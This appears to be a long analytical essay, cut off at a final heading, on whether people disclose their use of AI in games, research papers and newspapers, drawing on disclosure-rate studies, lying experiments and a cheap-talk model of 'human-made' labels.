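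In the sample of 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, 17.9% disclosed AI use, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales* reports raw averages of 4 first-month reviews for games with a disclosure and 7 for games without one. After adjusting for differences such as publisher, genre and the developer's experience, Burton found that games with a disclosure had about 53% fewer reviews. The gap was larger for more accomplished developers, but Burton found that AI made no difference for low-quality games.

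A developer who has already used AI can't tell from the analysis how many of those 53 lost reviews would come back if the game's page didn't mention it, because the analysis combines the penalty for using AI with the penalty for disclosing it. Burton's figures fit two cases equally well. In the first, the AI artwork makes a game less appealing, so that it would get only, say, 70 reviews even if nobody knew about the AI. Disclosure then lowers the count from 70 to 47, and hiding the AI would recover 23 reviews. In the second, the artwork is just as good as before, so disclosure accounts for the whole drop from 100 to 47, and hiding the AI would recover all 53.

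To separate the two penalties, Burton would have had to compare AI games that disclosed with similar AI games that did not, but nobody has a reliable list of the undisclosed ones. He assumed that most developers follow the rule because breaking it would risk their main source of income. If many break it, some of the games he counted as free of AI actually used it. If AI also makes games less appealing, these games lower the comparison group's average and make the combined penalty look smaller than it is.

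The gap may also have causes other than AI. Notebookcheck reports that Game Oracle said it could not cleanly measure budget, marketing or production quality, and studios that are short of money may be more likely to use AI. Game Oracle estimated, in a passage PC Gamer quotes, that a hidden cause would have to nearly triple the odds of using AI and also reduce reviews by 22% to explain the whole gap. The 22% looks too low, since something that reduces reviews by 22% can't produce a 53% gap by itself. But a tiny budget could easily reduce reviews by more than 22%, so the 53% is best read as an upper estimate of how much disclosure itself reduces reviews on Steam.

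A growing share of new games carry an AI disclosure, despite the apparent penalty. The share was about 20% for 2025 releases, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use 'are up 800%' this year* (2025). By mid-2026 it was roughly one in three, according to *Three years of AI on Steam*, a census of 53,597 games by the blogger fragwyz. In the same census, games with a disclosure still reached 100 reviews only about 55% as often as other games from the same month, and that ratio had not improved in two years.

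The rising share probably reflects more use of AI rather than more honesty about it. Most developers also have little to lose. About 28% of the games got no reviews, and fragwyz estimates that the median game among the rest earned around $300. Developers of successful games seem to word their disclosures more carefully. Among AI games with at least 1,000 reviews, 59% of disclosures used words that downplay the AI, such as "assist" or "supplementary", compared with 41% among games that flopped.

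Of the AI games with significant revenue, 22% added their disclosure only after release, many around the time Valve rewrote its policy in January 2026. Some of these developers may have misunderstood the old rule. Whatever the reason, a developer who discloses a year late has avoided most of the penalty, because most sales come soon after launch.

### How much trust silence receives

If audiences treated silence as a confession, hiding AI use would gain nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested how people interpret silence in a laboratory game with 324 participants. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to a sender, who could report it or leave the message blank, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed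 higher.

The theory of unravelling predicts that, under these conditions, every sender with a 2 or higher will report and a receiver who sees a blank message will guess 1. Senders with high numbers behaved as predicted, but those with a 2 did not.

| Number drawn | Theory | Share reported, without feedback | Share reported, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always report | 93–97% | 95% |
| 4 | Always report | 93–95% | 96% |
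| 3 | Always report | 78–82% | 85% |
| 2 | Always report | 42–43% | 50% |
| 1 | Either choice | 11% | 11% |

Receivers trusted blank messages too much. In sessions where they never learned the true number, their guesses for these messages averaged between 2.24 and 2.28, while the actual numbers averaged between 1.73 and 1.80. A sender with a 2 therefore lost nothing by staying silent, and a sender with a 1 who stayed silent raised the receiver's guess by an average of 0.75 to 1 compared with admitting the number.

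Receivers did not become more suspicious when Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten, and their guesses were about as far off as before. Showing them how often senders had reported each number didn't help either, although many had played as senders themselves. Their guesses did improve when they learned the true number after every round. In the last 15 rounds of those sessions, receivers guessed 1.50 on average, when the truth averaged 1.46.

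Portrait buyers rarely learn whether AI made what they bought, so they are closer to the receivers who got no feedback. They also have less reason than those receivers to be suspicious of silence. The illustrator may be silent only because she has no proof, whereas every silent sender in the laboratory could have proved the number for free.

Suspicion also has to change what people buy before it hurts a silent seller. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. A language model identified the reviews in which the reviewer suspected AI authorship, and its labels matched a human reader's on 49 of 50 reviews. Reviewers suspected AI in about 4% of all the reviews and in 35% of those for books about generative AI. The 20 books with at least one such review had a slightly better median bestseller rank (5.5) than the 51 comparable books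 without one (7), but the difference was well within chance.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Dibia took most of the books from the top ten of their categories, so a book whose sales had collapsed after an accusation would not be in the sample. Popular books also attract more reviews, and so more chances of an accusation. But the sample does show that a book can sell very well while prominent reviews call it AI-generated. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* kept a rating of 4.1 stars although half of its critical reviews in the sample raised suspicions of AI. Dibia also cites work by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran detection software on 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to sales records. Books with a lot of detected AI text reached top positions, and none of them disclosed it.

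Honest authors can attract the same suspicion. Two reviewers in Dibia's sample accused books from 2018 and 2019, which came out before ChatGPT existed.

An author who used no AI might want to prevent this by saying so. Carnevale and his colleagues tested that in a second experiment, about an advertising employee with a strong reputation for creativity. Participants read one of four versions, in which the employee

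- used AI for creative work
- used AI only for administrative tasks such as scheduling
- avoided AI because creativity should come from one's own thoughts
- said nothing about AI.

Carnevale reports that admitting AI use harmed the employee's reputation, but denying it was no better than saying nothing. Participants probably assumed that a creative person had done the work without AI unless they heard otherwise. If so, denial could become more useful as audiences grow more suspicious. It would also become more tempting for people who did use AI.

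### When somebody else reveals it

In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell most when a third party exposed someone's AI use, for instance with an AI detector. *The transparency dilemma* describes the penalty for disclosure as "comparatively weaker", so people who hide their AI use risk losing more trust than they would by disclosing it.

*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, compared silence, denial, disclosure and late discovery in one experiment. In December 2024, the researchers showed 1,500 American adults four real health messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). One group saw no mention of AI, and another saw a statement that the CDC had not used it. Two groups saw a label saying that AI had edited or generated the messages. The last group was told that AI had generated the messages only after reading all four. As far as the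 researchers knew, the messages contained no AI-generated material, so every effect came from the claims about AI.

People who saw an AI disclosure at the start found the messages less credible and learned 17% less from them. They also thought the CDC was less trustworthy and less expert. But discovering the AI use late did more damage to the CDC's credibility and made the agency look less transparent. People who heard nothing about AI did not suspect it had been used.

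The late group found out after the messages had already had their effect, so the discovery hurt only the agency's reputation. An organisation that will need the public's trust next month has a strong reason to avoid that damage, but a seller who can close one shop and open another under a new name has much less to lose from exposure.

Outside the laboratory, exposure can bring penalties that a trust questionnaire doesn't measure, such as the two awards that *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* lost. But PC Gamer notes that the game still won plenty of awards that year, and that *Crimson Desert*, which also used AI placeholder art, sold millions of copies. Exposure seems to do less harm when people already love the product, though we can't tell from two hit games how most developers would fare.

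### When disclosure costs little, or even helps

Several studies have found a smaller penalty or none. Long and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people distrust headlines labelled "AI-generated" largely because they assume that AI did everything. The penalty disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had only helped with a draft or improved its clarity. Schilke and Reimann found that such explanations did not remove the penalty. The findings may differ because a headline reader judges a piece of information, while a student or client judges a person they depend on.

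*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and varied how much of the work AI had done. Not every disclosure lowered trust, and about two thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. Only 40 people took part, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in trust.

Research papers are the clearest exception. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and co-authors in which machine-learning experts read three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one written by a language model, and one edited by a language model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often.

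A likely explanation is that the labels ended the experts' suspicions. Experts who had to guess could suspect every version, including the human one. In most other experiments, people who heard nothing about AI had no particular reason to think of it, so disclosure raised a new doubt. The experts also had no reason to distrust the researchers who gave them the labels. An author's own statement might reassure them less.

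Authors increasingly have to persuade AI reviewers too. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that requires a section on AI use. They replaced only that section, using statements ranging from no AI use to AI as the sole author. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews, with ratings from 0 to 10. The reviewers were three Gemini models, two Claude models and Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text.

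The researchers found no evidence of a penalty for declaring help with writing, code or research. Average ratings differed by −0.07 to +0.13 points from those for the same papers with a statement of no AI use, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Jev gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step. The other three reviewers did not. Gemini 4 Argon's rating fell by 0.48 points when it was asked only for a rating and by 0.32 when it wrote a full review first. All six reviewers lowered their ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points, when the statement said that AI had done everything.

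Even a small drop can matter near the acceptance cut-off. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer accepts the best 27.4% of papers, ICLR's acceptance rate in 2026. They then added a declaration of the agent to one accepted paper at a time. For the three reviewers with a significant penalty, the share of accepted papers rejected on a second reading was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the declaration than without it.

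These reviewers lowered their ratings after reading the experiments, without checking the code or data, though a reviewer could reasonably doubt experiments that an agent ran. The study used only one wording for each level of AI use, so the reviewers may have reacted to particular phrases. Real conferences also combine several reviews with a human decision, and the study leaves open how human reviewers would respond to the same statements.

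### What pays when nobody will check

In the model by Wu and colleagues, someone who cares only about the consequences gains by hiding AI use whenever

*β*(*p* + *k*) < *f*

that is, whenever the expected loss from being caught is smaller than the loss from disclosing. The experiments suggest that being caught costs more than disclosing, but they don't establish how much more, and this makes a big difference. Suppose disclosure costs a designer 20 units of trust. If exposure costs 30, hiding pays unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. If exposure costs 100, the designer should disclose once the chance is above one in five.

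Someone who expects never to be checked can ignore the consequences of being caught. In that position, the illustrator's competitor would say nothing about AI and keep the higher price. If Carnevale's result holds for the illustrator's customers, she would gain nothing by denying AI use, so she has little reason to speak up either. Both then stay silent, and customers as trusting as Jin's receivers overpay the competitor.

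Researchers who must fill in a disclosure section can understate their use of AI. An author whose AI agent ran the experiments could write that AI polished the text. In the test by Leysen and colleagues, that statement did not detectably lower the scores from any of the six reviewers, while the truthful one lowered them by up to 0.48 points. They conclude that such reviewers give authors a reason to understate what AI did, especially for the agentic work that readers would most like to know about. Even so, in 24 of the 160 real ICLR statements they read, authors admitted that AI had done research work largely on its own.

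## How many people disclose AI use when nobody checks?

The ICLR authors who disclosed handing research work to AI could have kept it to themselves. Counts of disclosures elsewhere suggest that most authors don't disclose their AI use. But the measured rates range from about one paper in a thousand to nearly two thirds, partly because disclosure varies by field and partly because researchers have counted different things.

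To judge honesty from a disclosure rate, researchers also need an estimate of how many people used AI. If 6% of authors disclose AI use, they could be the only ones who used it, or there could be ten undisclosed users for each of them. The estimate of total use is usually less reliable than the disclosure rate.

### Seventy-six papers out of 75,172

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Nearly all of these allowed it but required disclosure, and only 27 journals banned it. He and Bu also obtained the full text of 75,172 papers published since the start of 2023. Only 76 of them, about 0.1%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing.

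In early 2023, only about one paper in 10,000 disclosed AI use. By the first three months of 2025, the share had reached 0.43%. The 2025 figure is uncertain because it represents at most 19 disclosures among the sample's 4,513 papers from that year. He and Bu estimated that signs of AI writing were about 40 times as common as disclosures that quarter, or roughly 17%.

They reached this estimate without deciding which papers contained AI text. The method, which they took from Liang (2025), relies on the fact that language models use some words more often than people do. Suppose that "pivotal" makes up 1 in every 1,000 adjectives in abstracts written by people and 11 in every 1,000 in abstracts written by AI. If it makes up 3 in every 1,000 in a particular month, the AI share *a* for that month satisfies

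1(1 − *a*) + 11*a* = 3

so *a* is 0.2. The real method compares the frequencies of all the adjectives at once and picks the share that makes the observed counts most likely. He and Bu checked the trend with three other methods, including an online AI detector, and got similar results.

A group estimate can't identify individual undisclosed users or distinguish polishing from wholesale generation, so a share of 20% could mean that AI wrote a fifth of the abstracts or lightly edited many more. He and Bu warn that the formulaic style of some technical fields, or the habits of non-native English writers, may look like AI writing. The 40-to-1 ratio therefore compares two totals and doesn't mean that they identified 40 people who used AI and found that 39 hadn't disclosed it.

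The number of disclosures is uncertain too. He and Bu looked for them in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals collect them through the submission system or a cover letter, which readers never see. Some authors whom He and Bu counted as not disclosing AI use may have told their editor about it.

### Did journals with a policy do better?

He and Bu found no significant difference in the growth of AI writing between journals with an AI policy and those without one. Their paper takes its title from this finding, but the finding is a poor test of a disclosure rule. Most of the policies explicitly allow AI for writing, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce its use.

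A better test is whether authors at journals with a policy disclosed more often. Those journals made up 70% of the journals and published two thirds of the 76 papers with disclosures. The result depends on their share of all 75,172 papers, which He and Bu don't report. If it was half, their authors disclosed twice as often as authors elsewhere. If it was 70%, their authors disclosed slightly less often, and if it was 80%, half as often.

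Even the missing number would not show whether the policies increased disclosure. He and Bu recorded the policies in 2025 but not when journals adopted them, so they may have counted a 2023 paper as subject to a policy that did not yet exist. Their sample also leans heavily towards open-access journals, whose papers are easier to download. The data show no sign that the policies had an effect, but they can't rule one out.

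### What authors tell editors

Publishers can count the disclosures that readers don't see. Since 2023, the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has required every author to answer a question about AI use. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, covers 82,829 manuscripts submitted between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of them, and the monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%.

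The rate was 4.1% at one of these journals, *JAMA Network Open*. But *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a disclosure of AI writing in only 15 of 7,251 articles from the same journal, or 0.2%. The two samples aren't fully comparable, because Wolfrath and colleagues counted only help with writing, included articles from before ChatGPT, and saw only accepted manuscripts. Still, the twentyfold gap suggests that published papers are an unreliable record of what authors have told editors.

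Wolfrath and colleagues also ran a commercial AI detector on the articles. It flagged 195 of them, including 11.3% of those from March 2025, the last month in the sample. Only six of the 195 (3.1%) disclosed AI use, which is close to He and Bu's figure of one in 40. The detector missed nine of the 15 articles that disclosed AI use, perhaps because their authors had used it lightly. It presumably also missed many articles whose authors used AI without disclosing it.

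The BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, began requiring authors to disclose AI use in April 2024. Over the following months, authors disclosed it in 1,431 of 25,114 submissions (5.7%), according to *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues. The paper compares this with surveys in which 50–76% of researchers said they used AI. The comparison overstates how often researchers fail to disclose AI use, because someone who uses AI for some work may not have used it for a particular manuscript.

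An audit by the American Association for Cancer Research avoids this problem by testing the manuscripts. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report in *Nature* that 23% of the abstracts submitted to the association's journals in 2024 probably contained AI-generated text. Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the association required it. If BMJ authors used AI about as often as these cancer researchers, the 5.7% who disclosed it would also be roughly a quarter of users. This rough calculation suggests that a direct question from the publisher brings out many more disclosures than appear in published papers, but that most users still don't disclose their use.

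### Newspapers rarely mention it

Newspaper readers see few disclosures either. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran a detector on about 186,000 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated, far more than its reported false-alarm rate could explain. They then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure in seven.

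Most of the writers who did not disclose their AI use broke no published rule, because 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public policy on AI. Smaller newspapers used AI more. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the AI detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Most of the opinion writers whose work it flagged were occasional contributors, including politicians and executives, rather than staff columnists. Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers ask outside contributors to state their AI use when they submit an article.

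The researchers checked 100 articles labelled as AI-generated and 100 labelled as human-written, and found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. The difference may arise because careless newsrooms are more likely to use AI, but a disclosure would still have warned readers to be careful.

### Where disclosure is common

Computer scientists disclose much more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI statements in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

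One explanation is where each venue asked authors to disclose AI use. ICLR encouraged them to put the statement in a separate section, while EMNLP let them put it in the main text or a checklist. A separate section reminds authors of the rule and makes an omission easier to notice. But the JAMA Network and the BMJ Group asked every author directly and had disclosure rates of 2.7% and 5.7%, so a dedicated place to disclose can't be the whole explanation.

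ICLR's organisers also say that authors must disclose any use of a language model, and that they reject papers whose authors used one extensively without saying so. They planned to use detectors to choose papers for closer inspection, but to reject a paper only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as invented references. They announced these steps after reviewers had read the papers, citing an earlier policy. Authors could have known the rule when they submitted, but perhaps not how firmly the organisers would apply it.

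The third explanation is that these authors have little to lose by disclosing. AI reviewers in the experiment by Leysen and colleagues did not detectably mark down papers for declaring help with writing. Researchers who build and study language models probably also expect little disapproval from colleagues for using one to improve their English.

Mathematicians post preprints before any editor or reviewer can demand a statement about AI use, so their preprints show how often people disclose it out of habit alone. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read all 152 new preprints in classical analysis and representation theory from one week in September 2026. In 53, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself. In another eight, they reported only other uses, such as editing, and in six they said they had used no AI. The remaining 85 had no statement.

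Forty percent of these papers disclosed AI use without a compulsory field or a threat of rejection, and most of those disclosures concerned the research rather than the prose. De Bie thinks actual use was higher. Authors may have been open because readers can check a proof whoever wrote it, so they have less to fear from admitting that AI helped.

| Sample | How authors disclose | Share with a disclosure |
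|---|---|---|
| Leading journals, early 2025 (He and Bu) | In the paper, usually required | 0.43% |
| JAMA Network, 2023–2025 (Perlis and colleagues) | Required question at submission | 2.7% |
| BMJ Group, 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | Required question at submission | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Main text or checklist | 40% |
| Mathematics preprints, September 2026 (De Bie) | Authors' own choice | 40% |
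| ICLR 2026 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Separate section | 64% |

Some of the spread comes from timing. AI was more capable and more widely used in September 2026 than in 2024, so equally honest authors would have had more to disclose. The samples also mix submitted, accepted and published papers. But growth in use can't explain why so few of the suspected users in medicine disclosed their use.

### Ninety-five identical statements

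Disclosures can be common without being informative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one statement repeated word for word in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common. It says that a language model polished the text but played no part in the ideas, methods or experiments, and that the authors take full responsibility for the content. An AI detector flagged the statement as AI-generated.

The statement may be true of all 95 papers, since many researchers use AI to polish their writing. But authors who paste in a ready-made paragraph may not have thought about what AI did in their own project, and a reader can't tell which of them have. The 95 papers are less than 1% of the ICLR submissions with statements, so this is an extreme case.

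The other statements also leave out much of what readers want to know. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI use for 21 research tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data scored highest, at 4.02, followed by developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses. Editing for readability scored among the lowest. Of the ICLR authors who disclosed AI use, 96.5% mentioned editing and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data.

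Authors may use AI for editing far more often than for generating data, so the gap does not prove that they hide other uses. But the same gap would also appear if authors admitted only the uses that do them no harm. Nearly half of the ICLR statements also listed tasks that AI had not done, the detail that the surveyed researchers considered least necessary. Such a denial is easy to write and hard to check, and it protects the author's credit for the ideas.

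### Confusion and concealment

In an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unclear about what they were supposed to disclose (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). Only 36% kept records of their AI use, so many of the others would struggle to give a full account even if they wanted to.

Unclear rules are often why people don't disclose AI use. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences, most of them based on the policies of four large professional societies. None of these societies specifies what details a statement should contain, and two ask authors to disclose any use without saying much about when or where. Authors can't easily rely on common sense either, because the surveyed researchers disagreed widely about what should be disclosed. Their ratings of the need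 to disclose also rose by about half a point when AI did most of the work on a task, and fell by nearly as much when the author did. A rule that only lists tasks would not account for who did more of the work.

Ordinary words can be ambiguous too. De Bie points out that "proofreading" a mathematics paper could mean correcting its English or checking its proofs. Bradford reports in *The Scientist* that Glynn, a critic of He and Bu's conclusions, proposes that publishers stop exempting "light editing" from disclosure because nobody can say where it ends.

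Some people don't know they have used AI. Avi Staiman, who runs a company that edits academic papers, notes in The Scholarly Kitchen that AI now comes built into common office software. Russell and colleagues describe a newspaper article that appears to be written by a person but contains an apparently AI-generated quotation, probably supplied by the person quoted. A reporter in that position could sincerely say the article involved no AI.

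Other authors hide their AI use. Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers, says the main reason they give for not disclosing is fear of a hostile editor or reviewer. His company receives a growing number of requests to remove traces of AI from texts. Some authors also know that publishers rarely check. In an extreme case, Russell and colleagues found a newspaper that consisted entirely of AI-generated articles attributed to invented reporters.

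Confusion about the rules and fear of judgment are hard to separate in practice. In the Oxford survey, 44% of researchers feared that disclosing AI use would make others think less of their work, and at least 18% were both confused and afraid. One respondent made their AI use "undetectable" because they were unsure what to disclose. Uncertainty about the rules might explain why someone would leave a form blank, but it doesn't explain hiding their AI use.

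A vague rule also makes it safer to hide AI use, because an author who is caught can plausibly claim to have misunderstood the rule. This lowers *p*, the penalty for hidden AI use in the model by Wu and colleagues.

A polite request can help when people fail to disclose out of honest confusion. De Bie emailed the authors behind all 152 preprints to ask for a statement, or to thank them if they had already written one. When he published his results, several authors had promised to add a statement in their next revision, but he had received only 33 replies, and people with something to hide could easily ignore the email. Clearer instructions should therefore lead to more disclosures, mainly from people who were already willing to make them.

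### Should journals still ask?

Some editors have concluded that it isn't worth asking authors whether they used AI. In a 2026 editorial, Harlan Krumholz defended the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*'s policy of holding authors responsible for their papers instead of asking about AI help with writing. Cademartiri (2026) agrees in *The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era*, because a fabricated reference is equally bad whether it came from a chatbot or a tired researcher, and reviewers have to check the evidence either way.

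Fairness is another argument for JACC's approach. Cademartiri notes that a disclosure rule makes non-native English speakers label the help that lets them compete equally with native speakers. Mohapatra and Pruthi, who want to keep disclosure, accept part of this objection. They suggest hiding statements about language help from reviewers until the review is over, so that authors don't reveal their background. Turner adds that reviewers may distrust a paper if its author admits using AI, and may not believe an author who denies it. He also expects the rules to eventually seem as outdated as a requirement to declare spellchecking would now.

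In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) draws the opposite conclusion, based on his work on the programme committee of SODA 2027, an algorithms conference. Of the 42 papers he handled, at least 12 were of low quality and relied heavily on AI. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but had not noticed that the later proofs were empty. The conference does not require reviewers to read past the first ten pages. The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it and wanted to see whether AI-generated work could get past human referees.

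SODA already required disclosure, but Kretschmer considers its rule too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it were rarely punished, and few of those who followed it gave enough detail to help a reviewer. He therefore wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements.

His experience shows a weakness in the case for JACC's policy, which relies on reviewers to check the evidence. Reviewers with dozens of papers can't check everything, and they would know where to look if an author honestly noted that AI wrote the proofs in the final section. But people who submit papers they have never read are unlikely to fill in a longer form truthfully, so a detailed rule would help most with honest authors whose disclosures are too brief.

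The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. JACC still expects authors to report AI they used to conduct the research, and Kretschmer's worst examples concern the research rather than the prose. A medical journal can often separate a clinical trial from the article that describes it. This is much harder in mathematics, where a model that writes out a proof may also have found it.

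Medical journals also disagree with each other. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that JAMA now requires specific disclosures in the acknowledgements and bans AI-generated references and opinion pieces.

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a compromise in which authors would have to say whether AI had generated synthetic data, developed theory or proposed hypotheses, but disclosing language editing would be optional. This would remove most of the burden that JACC's supporters object to and lose little information, since many current statements mention only polishing. It would also force authors who used AI for the research to admit it or lie, whereas a vague rule lets them truthfully disclose only grammar edits. Authors could all end up copying the proposal's template, so Mohapatra and Pruthi ask them to describe in it how they checked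 the AI's work, for example by naming the tests they ran on its code.

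## When does an uncheckable claim stay honest?

Some people admit to using AI even when the admission could hurt them and they could safely lie, as some of the ICLR authors did. Cheap-talk theory allows for this when speakers and listeners want much the same thing. Otherwise it predicts that claims will be uninformative, because it assumes that lying has no consequences for the speaker. But many people dislike lying, and some risk losing customers. Whether a disclosure stays honest depends on how these deterrents compare with the gain from lying.

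### How much people lie when nobody can check

Economists measure the dislike of lying with an experiment in which participants roll a die in private, report the number and usually earn more for a higher one. People who cared only about money would therefore always report the best-paid number. The experimenter can't tell whether a particular person lied, but can compare the group's reports with what honest reporting would produce.

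*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies that used dice, coins or similar draws, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. The average was 0.234 on a scale where 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is what a group would earn by always claiming the maximum. People gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a coin toss paid $1 for heads, that average would mean about 62% of people claimed heads when only 50% had tossed it, so roughly a quarter of those who tossed tails would have lied.

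Higher stakes made almost no difference. The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and an extra dollar moved the average by 0.005 or less. Some people also seem to have lied only moderately. In almost all the experiments with six-sided dice, participants claimed the second-best result more often than honest rolls would produce. An author who admits to AI polishing when AI wrote the first draft is similarly telling only part of the truth.

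To find out why people hold back from lying, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants. People exaggerated less when the experimenters could see the true draw on a computer, even though lying still carried no penalty. When the share of winning draws in an urn rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points, probably because a claim to have won then looked less suspicious. The researchers concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

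Wanting to look honest matters less when no evidence could ever expose a lie. Kajackaite and Gneezy, in *Incentives and cheating* (2017), used a "mind game" to remove the fear of exposure. In games of this kind, people think of an outcome, see the real one and say whether the two match, so even a hidden camera couldn't catch a lie. People lied more in this game, and they lied more as the reward grew. Many seemed to have their own level of reluctance to lie, and to lie once the reward outweighed it.

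Most AI use leaves some trace, such as prompts in an account history. But a seller who is sure nobody will ever look is in much the same position as a player of the mind game, so a larger premium for human work should produce more false claims.

### What a cost of lying does to a claim

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. The cost can be a bad conscience, the effort of faking evidence, or a penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. This cost grows faster as the lie gets bigger.

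Suppose again that a writer wants an editor to believe that the human share of a text is 0.1 higher than it is. When lying carried no penalty, the writer could honestly choose only between "mostly AI" and "mostly human". Now suppose that exaggerating carries a penalty equal to the square of the exaggeration, on the same scale as the writer's loss from the editor's estimate. A writer whose true share is 0.5 then claims about 0.6. The editor expects this, subtracts 0.1 and arrives at the truth. The writer still has a reason to exaggerate, because the editor would take a claim of 0.5 to mean 0.4.

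This works until the claims reach the top of the scale. Nobody can claim a share above 1, so in this example everybody with a true share above 0.86 says that a person wrote the entire text. The editor can't tell these writers apart and estimates 0.93 for all of them. If lying costs half as much, the usual exaggeration doubles to about 0.2, and everybody above 0.76 makes the top claim. Kartik shows that some writers with different true shares will make the top claim however costly lying is, although very few do when the cost is very high.

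"No AI was used" is the most favorable claim an author can make about AI use, so it should be the least reliable kind of AI disclosure. An admission of some AI use is more informative, if readers allow for the usual understatement. Authors who report their AI use exactly lose out, because readers who assume every disclosure is understated will think they used more AI than they did.

### A label that stays partly honest

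In Kartik's model, all writers are equally averse to lying, but real people vary in how much they mind it. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this variation affects a simple "human" label.

In a simple example, half of makers work by hand and half use AI. Buyers would pay a premium of 10 for work they knew a person had made. Everyone who works by hand labels their work as human-made, so buyers know that unlabelled work is AI-made. AI users risk no punishment for lying, but each has a private cost of lying, and these costs are spread evenly from 0 to 20.

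If *m* is the share of "human" labels that are true, the label earns a premium of 10*m*. AI users lie when their private cost is below this premium, which is true of a share *m*/2 of them. The share of true labels must therefore satisfy

*m* = ½ / (½ + ½ × *m*/2)

The solution is about 0.73, where the label earns a premium of 7.3 and 37% of AI users lie. This outcome is stable. If more AI users lied, the premium would fall and some would no longer find lying worth a bad conscience. If fewer lied, the premium would rise and some would go back to lying.

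| Makers who work by hand | Highest cost of lying | AI users who lie | Labels that are false | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 | 37% | 27% | 7.3 |
| Half | 5 | 100% | 50% | 5 |
| One fifth | 20 | 25% | 50% | 5 |

If the private costs reach only 5, every AI user lies. Half of the makers work by hand, so half of the labels are still true and the label earns 5. Even the most reluctant AI user therefore loses nothing by lying. Since every maker uses the label, buyers learn nothing from it.

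If the share of makers who work by hand falls to a fifth, AI users lie less often because the label earns less. The share of AI users who lie drops from 37% to 25%, but there are now four AI users for every maker who works by hand, so half of the labels are false. A survey of AI users would show honesty improving while buyers found the label less reliable. Partial honesty can therefore be stable even as the label loses much of its value.

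The table assumes that the makers who work by hand stay in business. Suppose a piece costs 6 more to make by hand than to generate. A premium of 7.3 covers the difference, but with a premium of 5 these makers would earn more by openly using AI. The premium drops below 6 once fewer than about 31% of makers work by hand. After that, each maker who stops working by hand lowers it further, as in Akerlof's market. The label can collapse even though about 70% of AI users were honest when the decline began.

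### Can a pledge make lying harder?

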